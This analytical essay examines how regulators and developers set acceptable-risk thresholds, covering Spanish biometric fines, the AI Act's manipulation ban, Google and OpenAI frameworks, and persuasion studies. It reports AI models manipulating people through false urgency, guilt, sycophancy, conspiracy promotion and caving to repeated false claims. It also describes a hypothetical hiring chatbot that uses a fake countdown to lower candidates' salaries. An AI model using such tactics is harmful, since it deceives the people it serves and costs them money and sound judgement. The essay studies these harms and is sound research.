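Suppose a fourteen-week wait would cost the retailer 100,000 euros, and the retailer thinks a generous grade has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a fine of 500,000 euros. The expected fine is then 25,000 euros, so consulting seems to cost more than it saves. Consultation would pay for itself only if the chance of a fine exceeded 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out the cost of having to switch the system off later, which can be much larger than the fine. But a retailer that does not expect anyone to read its assessment will not give that cost much weight either.

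### FC Barcelona's low grades

In 2023 FC Barcelona, a football club with about 143,000 members, updated its membership register online and used face and voice recognition to check who was responding. According to Rijo, the club's assessment listed 17 risks and rated 14 of them as low. The AEPD fined the club 500,000 euros on 18 December 2025 (date from IUSPORT's *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*).

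The regulator fined the club only for breaching Article 35. It closed a separate count about the use of biometric data, as PPC Land reported in *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club's aim of updating the register and preventing impersonation was legitimate, according to IUSPORT's commentary. According to datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*, the decision was based on the club's failure to carry out an adequate assessment before it deployed a high-risk system.

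The club may have been punished because it rated its risks too low or because it gave too little argument for its ratings. The outcome fits both explanations equally well, since either fault makes an assessment inadequate. A club with excellent safeguards might really have mostly low risks, so the ratings could have been correct but poorly supported.

The count of 14 low risks out of 17 is weak evidence because it depends on how the club divided up its risks. If it had split one low risk, such as data theft, into theft of face data, theft of voice data and theft of identity documents, it could have reported 16 low risks out of 19 without changing the system. A regulator learns more from the three risks that were not low, and from whether the club needed anyone's face or voice data at all.

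### Aena's two consultations

The airport operator Aena is a better test because it consulted the regulator, as Article 36 seems to encourage. Aena let passengers register their faces at a kiosk and then pass through security and boarding without showing documents. It ran three pilots between 2019 and June 2022 and introduced the system at eight Spanish airports from October 2023. It consulted the AEPD in January and November 2020 and acknowledged both times that the processing was high-risk. PPC Land gives this history in *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*, but the figure in the headline is wrong. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), records a fine of 10,043,002 euros for a single breach of Article 35.

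The fine is slightly more than 10 million euros, so the regulator must have relied on the ceiling of 2 per cent of turnover. The law firm CMS lists it as Spain's largest data protection fine. The AEPD also suspended all of Aena's biometric processing until the company completes a proper assessment. Aena had already stopped this processing in June 2024.

The regulator found fault with nearly every step of the assessment:

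- **Description.** It was not systematic, and Aena produced several versions, some of which differed from the documents it had used while the system was running.
- **Necessity.** Aena did not show why it needed face recognition when less intrusive checks existed. The system also stored more data than a manual check, as Fox Rothschild notes in *10 Million EUR Fine Demonstrates Scope of Effort Needed for DPIAs* (2025).
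- **Risks.** The assessment lacked a proper account of the risks to individuals, and it did not identify which risks still had inadequate safeguards.
- **Review.** Aena had not fixed how often it would revisit the assessment, what changes would trigger a review or who would be responsible.

Aena had used only the AEPD's own risk software, GESTIONA, and the regulator held that this was not enough. An organisation that fills in the EDPB's template or the Catalan software also has to supply its own argument, because a regulator's form only helps to organise one.

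Aena also argued that each pilot was a separate project, to be judged by the standards of its time. The regulator treated them as one continuous operation with one purpose. This approach prevents a company from testing a system on a few thousand people at a time and never assessing the whole operation. Passengers' consent could make the use of biometric data lawful, but it did not remove the duty to assess the risk.

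### Missing reasons or wrong answers?

One reading of these cases is that regulators punish an organisation for failing to explain why its processing is necessary and proportionate, and care much less about whether its risk scores are right. CMS supports this reading, since it attributes the Aena fine to the company's failure to show that the processing met those two requirements. Aena's statement of 25 November 2025 also supports it indirectly, by calling the duty to prepare an assessment a "formal obligation" (Aena, 2025). In the same statement, the company described the fine as disproportionate and announced that it would go to court.

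This reading is too narrow, because the AEPD also objected to the description, the risks and the plans for review. More importantly, Aena did give a reason on necessity. When the AEPD suggested contactless national identity cards as an alternative, Aena replied that these would identify passengers just as well but would not speed up the flow of people, which was the purpose of the project. The AEPD found this reason insufficient.

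So the dispute was partly about substance, and it centred on how Aena defined its purpose. Face recognition is unnecessary if the purpose is to identify passengers, because an identity card is enough, but almost no other method will work if the purpose is to identify them as fast as possible. A company that may define its purpose as narrowly as it likes can pass any necessity test. In its 2024 opinion on face recognition at airports, the EDPB told organisations that, even where the technology is especially effective, they should consider whether less intrusive means could achieve their objective.

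The hiring tool has the same weakness. A retailer could describe the tool's purpose as "ranking 10,000 applications within an hour", which rules out recruiters from the start. If the retailer wrote "finding 2,000 suitable people to interview", it would have to explain why recruiters, a simpler questionnaire or the rival tool with a smaller shortfall would not be adequate.

It is safer to conclude that the Spanish regulator punishes organisations whose own documents do not support their decision to go ahead. In no published account of either case did the decision depend on the regulator changing a risk grade from "low" to "high". However, both decisions came from one regulator and concerned one technology, biometrics. A third Spanish case, in which the football league La Liga was fined 1 million euros in December 2024, also concerned biometrics, at stadium entrances, according to the GDPR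 Enforcement Tracker's entry for *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. The law gives face data special protection, so the necessity of using it is an obvious point for a regulator to challenge. A regulator examining a CV-ranking tool might spend more time on the risk grades.

Aena complains that the issue is a formality, saying that there were no leaks and nobody had to take part. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that the regulator was also worried about privacy and security risks in the system itself. A stronger reply to Aena is that an assessment is supposed to be done before anyone is harmed. Without one, passengers have to wait for a leak to find out whether anybody considered that risk. The court can reasonably consider whether 10 million euros is the right fine.

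### How organisations assess rights risks in practice

Fines show what happens to a few organisations that someone complained about. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied more ordinary practice in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It held interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden with outside experts and with organisations that provide or use AI systems for asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

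Many interviewees did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. They knew data protection best, having had years of practice under the GDPR, and many had also thought about discrimination. They paid much less attention to other rights, such as the right to education or to an effective remedy. They often relied on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA warns that this is not enough by itself, because people may trust a system's output too readily or fail to notice its errors.

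An interview study cannot show how common these habits are. But people who agree to talk about their rights assessments are probably more conscientious than average, so there is little reason to think that other organisations do better. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and practice may improve once they do. For the retailer, the findings suggest that a competent DPIA will cover the health inferences well, the shortfall of 120 women less well, and the inflexible scoring of work abroad, an epistemic harm, perhaps not at all.

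FRA also worried about the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption, which providers can claim for themselves. It concluded that self-assessment needs oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise.

### Alternatives to self-assessment

The law could instead require companies to ask permission before processing personal data. EU law had a version of this before 2018. The 1995 Data Protection Directive required companies to notify regulators of most processing, and required regulators to check the riskiest kinds in advance. The EU abandoned this system because general notification created a lot of paperwork without always improving protection.

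Regulators would probably struggle to staff a return to reviewing each assessment. If a national regulator received 10,000 assessments a year and each took an official three days, it would need about 136 full-time reviewers, which is more than many regulators employ in total. The officials would also know less about each system than the company that runs it.

Ireland relies more on informal contact. Its Data Protection Commission supervises the European operations of many large technology companies, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of engagement with organisations about their AI projects. The regulator makes recommendations, and a company can change its plans before anyone is harmed. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on European users' public posts at the Commission's request. Meta went ahead in 2025, giving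 users more notice and an easier way to object.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has rejected individual advice of this kind outside the formal consultation procedure. In an instruction published in the official gazette, BOE (2021), it reasoned that advising a company about a project could compromise the regulator's impartiality if it later had to investigate that project. The Aena case shows that this danger is real but manageable, since the AEPD had given its views in 2020 and still fined the company. However, an informal conversation leaves less of a record, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator was persuaded or gave in to pressure.

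California instead requires businesses to certify under penalty of perjury that their risk assessments are accurate, according to Fox Rothschild. This should discourage fabrication, but it does less to prevent optimism, because understating a risk in good faith is not perjury.

Publishing assessments would let outsiders check the reasoning at almost no burden to the regulator. At present, outsiders may have to file a formal complaint to see one. The Fundación Éticas Data Society, a Spanish advocacy group, asked Aena for its assessment in June 2022 and offered to let the company redact confidential parts, but Aena refused. The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council, upheld the group's complaint the following April, long after the pilots had ended. The group had a legal right to request the assessment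 only because Aena is a state-controlled company. Someone asking a private retailer has no such right, and on the EDPB's form organisations are only asked whether they intend to publish.

Self-assessment is probably unavoidable for most systems, but a regulator could call in a random 5 per cent of assessments for review. On the figures above, this would take about seven officials, and the sample would include assessments graded "medium", which never lead to a consultation. The retailer would then have to write each assessment knowing that the regulator might read it.

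## Drawing a line for manipulation and epistemic harm

A regulator that requests the retailer's assessment can check what data the hiring tool uses, but it will find nothing about the candidates whom the chat assistant persuaded, without their noticing, to accept a lower salary.

A change of belief, large or small, can also be good, bad or neither, whereas a larger shortfall of equally qualified women is worse than a smaller one. If the assistant convinces a candidate that the job includes night shifts, and it does, she is better informed. If it convinces her that nobody negotiates a starting salary, she may lose money. A questionnaire that recorded only how far her opinion moved could give both conversations the same score.

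The assistant may not show a deadline that isn't in the retailer's records. This rule prevents the fake countdown, but not flattery, guilt-tripping or a misleading choice of facts. The vendor cannot list every such tactic in advance, so it has to decide what manipulation is before it can set a limit on the rest.

### What a tester would count

Philosophers have defined manipulation in three main ways. Some describe it as influence that bypasses reasoning, as when a countdown makes people act before they think. Others describe it as exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness, debt or a common bias. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which works because the target does not notice it.

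All three definitions have counterexamples. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through fear more than argument, yet few people would call it manipulative. A shop that doubles the price of umbrellas in a storm exploits its customers' need without manipulating anyone. A relative who manipulates someone by making them feel guilty for moving away often does so openly.

The definition also changes the count. All 600 of the retailer's successful candidates saw the fake countdown. Suppose 150 of them were out of work, 540 believed the deadline was real, and the countdown raised the share who accepted at once from 55 to 70 per cent.

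| Definition | What a tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Candidates who met a tactic that works without giving reasons | 600 |
| Exploiting weakness | Candidates whose vulnerability added to the pressure | 150 |
| Hidden influence | Candidates who did not see how the assistant was influencing them | 540 |
| Any successful influence | Extra candidates who accepted at once | 90 |

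*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), combines parts of these definitions. It treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and it distinguishes two harms. Process harm occurs whenever a system attempts manipulation, because the attempt doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against her interests. On that view, the countdown caused 600 process harms and at most 90 outcome harms, since some of the 90 may have lost nothing by accepting early.

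Counting manipulative tactics seems the best starting point for a test before release, because the vendor can find them in the assistant's messages without knowing what went on in anyone's mind.

### "Significant harm" in the AI Act

EU law puts more weight on outcomes. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans a system only if it meets several conditions together, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
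- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of insurance pricing that exploits poorer customers' circumstances to charge them more.

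The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. A provider can break the first ban even if no human intends to deceive, according to DLA Piper (2025), and the Commission borrows the idea of material distortion from consumer protection law. The distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. An assistant that openly argues for a salary offer and leaves the candidate free to think it over is using lawful persuasion.

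The guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm. To judge whether a harm is significant, an authority considers its severity, context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines set no threshold for the amount of money or number of people.

The fake countdown is deceptive and changes what people do, so its legality depends mostly on the harm. If a candidate accepts 24,000 euros a year instead of 25,000, she loses 4 per cent of her pay for as long as she stays, and later rises may start from the lower figure. A quarter of the candidates were out of work, which also counts against the retailer. But the retailer could reply that everyone affected got a job at a wage they agreed to, and an authority could reasonably decide either way.

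A legislature can also leave out the harm condition. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from falsely telling consumers that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush their decision, and nobody has to prove a loss. The directive does not protect job candidates, because they are not consumers buying a product, but the vendor's own rule about deadlines also requires no proof of loss.

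The AI Act's condition has a sensible purpose, since without it the ban might cover much of advertising. Its weakness is that it may miss small losses spread across many people. A chatbot that cost 10 million users 20 euros each would cause a total loss of 200 million euros, though few of them would notice. The Act covers harm to groups and the guidelines consider scale, so an authority might add these losses together, but neither text provides a method for doing so. A provider that narrowly avoids the ban therefore still has to decide whether the remaining manipulation is acceptable.

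### The code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the AI Act, and they can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from such models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four of these risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

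The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It covers more methods than Article 5 because it includes persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception. But it is narrower in the scale of manipulation it covers, so one retailer's salary assistant would not qualify.

Under Commitment 4, developers specify their own criteria for an acceptable risk and then decide whether to go ahead. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may use different criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable. These rules are more demanding than the draft standard for high-risk systems, which requires objective criteria without prescribing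 their form. But developers still choose where each tier begins.

### What Google and OpenAI have written down

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines one "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and does not quantify "substantially" or "severe".

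A model below the critical level counts as acceptable. If a model reaches it, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what competitors already offer. Considering what competitors offer can loosen Google's limit whenever a rival loosens its own. The 2026 version also introduced lower levels for "significant" but not severe risks in some areas, though none for manipulation.

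Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the September version. The model changed people's minds more than material without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models. It did not reach the "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The results table gives no value for that threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on outside testing.

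OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk and graded it by comparison. A medium-risk model was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article, and a critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

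The code of practice brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its public summary of how it meets the code and a California law. The framework describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. But OpenAI published its loss-of-control tiers even though it calls most of them exploratory too, so the field's being young is a weak reason to leave out tiers for manipulation.

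The same document defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from a single incident. An influence campaign that swung an election might cause neither and would be hard to call a single incident.

OpenAI has a point about monitoring, which can spot a thousand accounts spreading the same message when no test before release would. Monitoring is much less likely to reveal an assistant that puts a little pressure on each candidate in private. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to examine a model's behaviour before release because developers can reliably observe it then.

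Both companies also treat the slowness of a harm as a reason for lighter measures. Google expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other misuse, and expects society to have some defences against it. This is less reassuring when people don't notice the harm, because it can then continue for years.

Neither Google's framework nor OpenAI's gives a number for manipulation. OpenAI's framework may change again. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting it in August 2026 after its Astra model approached a critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

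### Experiments that could supply a number

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how far opinions moved. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

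Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and giving it better instructions increased the effect by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to each person and using a larger model mattered less. The most successful methods worked by filling the conversation with information. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

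In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations, in which the models obtained nearly three times as much in donations as the humans. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved opinions about 5 points more than the humans did.

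Akbulut and colleagues come closest to testing manipulation itself. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Each participant rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided information cards or exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

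The researchers also used a language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the tested model was given only the goal.

The instructions made manipulative tactics more than three times as common. Yet in the same policy studies, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted, and both did better than the cards. In finance, the instructions did make the model better at strengthening existing beliefs. In health, the version without the instructions strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, which is another reason not to apply one population's threshold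 to another.

### Why points of opinion change are the wrong unit

A developer could turn these results into a rule, such as "no release if a conversation moves opinions by more than 10 points on average". This would be easy to test, but it would limit all persuasion, not only manipulation. The rule would treat three assistants the same if each moved opinions by 10 points, one with sound evidence, one with invented statistics and one by making people feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because people may have responded to good arguments, manipulative ones or both.

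An average also doesn't show which participants moved. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end of the scale to the other. A tester looking for exploited weakness would want to know whether those people were lonely or in debt.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, show that we can tell little from the size of a change in belief about whether people moved toward or away from a conspiracy theory. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief. People talked into a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more than people talked out of one, so satisfaction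 ratings would not have revealed the problem either.

These experiments also suggest a better measure. Telling a model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. A tester could run the same assistant twice, once as it will be sold and once restricted to accurate and relevant information. If the first version moves opinions by 12 points and the second by 4, the remaining 8 points need an explanation. This test would miss an assistant that misleads with carefully chosen facts, but it would separate much of the legitimate influence from the rest.

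Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could reverse the models' effect. A vendor could therefore look for hidden influence by telling test candidates how the assistant had tried to persuade them and counting how many would take back their decision. Some of them would have had second thoughts anyway, so the test needs a comparison group.

A limit on tactics is simpler, but the vendor must state whether it applies to responses or conversations. When 8.8 per cent of responses contain a tactic, a conversation with five responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one, if the responses are independent. If the vendor will accept a tactic in no more than 1 per cent of such conversations, the limit per response is about 0.2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that limit, the vendor would need about 1,500 responses with no tactics.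 An automated judge that wrongly flags 1 in 100 clean responses would produce about 15 false alarms in that sample, which people would have to check.

Some tests count attempts to persuade without involving participants. In August 2025, four leading models tried to persuade users nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on plainly harmful ones, according to the research group FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT and Claude models later improved while Gemini got worse, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour.

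Tadepalli argues that success in these studies has not carried over to the real world. In his view, if models were as persuasive in practice as in the studies, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using them with visible results. This is a good reason not to forecast harm by multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users. It is less reassuring about private manipulation, which would leave little visible evidence. Developers can still use experimental results to decide when to investigate further, even if those results can't predict the damage.

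### Substitutes for measuring epistemic harm

Epistemic harm is even harder to count because it doesn't require any intent to influence people. A model that states false claims in confident language can mislead people by accident. Testers therefore measure things that tend to accompany the harm.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of seven language models. When a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, the models affirmed it in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of their responses. Some models switched back and forth, so a test that asks each question only once can miss the fault. The rate also gives every falsehood equal weight, although believing in a five-sided square would harm few people, while a candidate who believes a false claim about notice periods could lose a job.

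**Sycophancy** means telling users what they want to hear. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments, flattering answers made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated those answers as better, so a developer that uses user ratings to decide what is acceptable will tend to approve sycophantic answers.

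**Political slant.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, and most are not about politics. If 1 answer in 100 were political, almost 1 per cent of those could be biased. The next month, Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compared how helpful the answers were. Its own leading models scored about 95 per cent for even-handedness, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic did not say what score would be too low for a model to be released.

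**Dependence.** Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils a chatbot to practise mathematics with. In a later exam without it, those who had used the ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Adults may not notice their own reliance. Wright reported in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (2026) that 86 per cent of participants in an Anthropic study followed the advice of its model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged its influence. Following good advice is not a harm, so a tester also needs to know how often people follow bad advice.

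A developer can improve any of these scores without helping users much:

| Measure | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|
| False claims | Mislead people with a selection of true facts |
| Sycophancy | Contradict users even when they are right |
| Political slant | Be equally unhelpful to both sides |
| Dependence | Give so little help that nobody relies on the model |

No major developer appears to have published a pass mark for any of the four. The retailer has an easier task than a general chatbot's developer, because it knows what its recruiters need to believe. It could add an error to 200 test summaries, such as leaving out a relevant job, then give half of its recruiters the CVs with these summaries and the other half only the CVs. If recruiters with only the CVs recognise the applicant's relevant experience in 180 cases and those with the summaries do so in 110, the summaries are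 making them worse at their job. The retailer could require the figure for recruiters with summaries to be no more than 5 per cent below the figure for those without. It could also ask recruiters what share of applicants have worked abroad and compare their guesses with the true figure.

### A wrong without an error

Such tests can miss a kind of harm that the philosopher Miranda Fricker described in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), in which people are wronged specifically as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. In one of her examples, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an Alabama jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it. Before the term "sexual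 harassment" existed, for example, women had difficulty describing what had happened to them at work.

The hiring tool could do the first without making a factual mistake. It might summarize one CV as "worked as an accountant in Leeds" and another as "says she worked as an accountant in Lagos". Both summaries are true, so the error rate is zero, but a recruiter will trust the Leeds applicant more.

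Correcting the results doesn't necessarily remove the wrong either. If applicants with foreign experience score five points too low, the vendor can add five points to each of their scores. The tool may then miss suitable people equally often in both groups but still rate every account of work abroad as doubtful.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that institutions can commit testimonial injustice through the way they judge credibility, even if no individual in them is prejudiced. That seems right for the hiring tool. One might object that software has no prejudices, and that a gap in a company register looks like an innocent mistake, which Fricker did not regard as testimonial injustice. But a vendor that knows its register omits most foreign and family firms, and still uses it to check applicants' claims, has chosen to disbelieve people who worked at those firms.

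Paired tests can catch some of this. The vendor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they say Leeds or Lagos, and count how often the tool adds "says" or "claims" to each version. It could also set a procedural rule that no recruiter may reject an applicant because of a summary the applicant has not had the chance to read and correct. An auditor can check whether the retailer follows that rule.

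Neither measure would show that a form has no category for someone who ran her father's shop while caring for him. The vendor is unlikely to test for a category it has never thought of, but an applicant who has done that work could point out the omission immediately.

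## Asking the public and affected people where the line should be

As well as asking applicants about missing categories, a vendor can ask them how large a shortfall of women, or how many wrongly doubted CVs, would be unacceptable. No measurement shows whether the tool's shortfall of 120 women is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call such judgements unavoidably value-laden, so the people who bear the harm have a claim to help make them.

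An opinion poll would give applicants a say, but most people have never had a reason to think about selection rates. Deliberative elicitation means giving members of the public evidence and time to argue before asking them where a line should lie. A panel can produce three kinds of answer:

- a ranking, such as "exposing a pregnancy is worse than writing a misleading summary"
- a trade-off, such as "we would give up 100 suitable candidates to restore 50 women's places"
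- a cut-off, such as "nobody should sell a tool with a shortfall above 50"

Only a cut-off is an acceptability threshold. A vendor can work out a cut-off from a trade-off if it knows what the tool offers in return, but not from a ranking.

### The juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2019 the ICO and a Manchester health research centre funded two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. The question was whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the procedure:

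1. Recruitment. Adverts drew 451 applicants. The organisers chose 18 for each jury to match the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the range of public opinion about automated decisions. Jurors received £500 for five days.
2. Evidence. Expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for one side, gave presentations and answered questions. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias.
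3. Discussion. In small groups, jurors listed the advantages and disadvantages of three systems in each of four settings.
4. Vote. Each juror voted anonymously and gave up to three reasons.

Of the 36 British jurors, 32 came through a job website, so they were not, strictly speaking, recruited by lot. In a civic lottery, organisers write to thousands of random addresses and draw a balanced panel from those who reply. Belgium recruited 60 people by lot for a panel on AI in 2024. Adverts miss people who never look for such work, but recruiting through a job website meant that many of the British jurors probably knew what it was like to apply for jobs.

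The votes differed sharply between medicine and the other settings:

| Setting | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that a job has one best candidate. They also thought an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. The retailer can learn that 27 of 36 informed people turned down the most accurate hiring system because it explained nothing. But the jurors chose between three fixed packages, and nobody asked how much accuracy they would give up before changing their minds, so the result is only a rough trade-off.

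### Panels that discussed a cut-off

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England must fund. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. For a long time its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE also had a Citizens Council of ordinary people, which by 2016 was meeting for two days a year, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016).

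In November 2008, 29 members of the NICE Citizens Council discussed when NICE should exceed its cost-effectiveness threshold. Two said never. The other 27 voted on 15 possible reasons, and the council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) lists the results. Saving a life got 24 votes, treating children 22 and helping socially disadvantaged patients 13. Nobody thought that persuasive lobbying should count. The votes rank the reasons but don't show how much extra NICE should pay for any of them.

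In 2025 NICE showed a panel the numbers it uses to give severe conditions priority. NICE multiplies a treatment's benefits by 1.2 if patients with the condition lose at least 85 per cent of their remaining healthy life, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 95 per cent. A second test uses the number of quality-adjusted life years lost. The Social Agency's *NICE Listens* reports that 30 people took part in four workshops totalling ten hours, and 23 attended all four. Participants found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, struggled to discuss them except in terms of "higher" or "lower", and did not agree on any change.

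Ten hours of discussion did not produce a cut-off even for health loss, which has a unit, so there is reason to doubt that a panel could supply a number for discrimination. The discussion did change how people reasoned. Many became more cautious about favouring severe conditions once they learned that money for a new treatment comes out of other patients' care.

A newer set of ICO juries got closer to a threshold. In July 2025, 32 people in Cardiff, Glasgow and Middlesbrough considered which data websites may use for advertising without asking. The organisers began with a scenario that used very little data and added more in steps, to find out how much intrusion people would accept (Thinks Insight & Strategy, *Citizens' Juries on New Routes to Viable Online Advertising*, 2025). Participants widely accepted websites using a person's country or region. They became uneasy about towns and objected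 most strongly to postcodes, though some did not mind even those. Everyone wanted websites to ask before tracking people from site to site.

"Region yes, town no" is a usable threshold because an engineer can build it and an auditor can check it. The method needs only an ordinal scale, since people only have to say where to stop. The vendor could show a panel a tool that reads job titles and dates, then one that also measures gaps between jobs, then one that guesses the reason for a gap, then one that shows the guess to a recruiter. The method works less well for the shortfall of women, because the steps are numbers and nothing obvious changes between a shortfall of 50 and one of 60.

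Anthropic's 2023 public constitution exercise was much larger. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals online. Participants did not debate or hear witnesses. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles, and it showed less bias on the *BBQ* questions than a model trained on the company's own principles. The public's principles described what a chatbot should be like but did not state how much bias would be too much.

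### Inferring a limit from choices

People who cannot name a number can often choose between two options. Computer scientists use such choices to infer which measure of performance a person has in mind. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that shows someone two classifiers with different error rates for each group and asks which is better. Each answer determines the next pair, and the answers gradually narrow down how much weight the person gives to equality compared with accuracy.

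In a related experiment, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause (2019) tested which definition of fairness people already hold. They showed online participants pairs of algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. Defining fairness as equal selection rates matched the participants' answers better than more complicated definitions did. The scenarios concerned crime and cancer, so a vendor should repeat the test for hiring.

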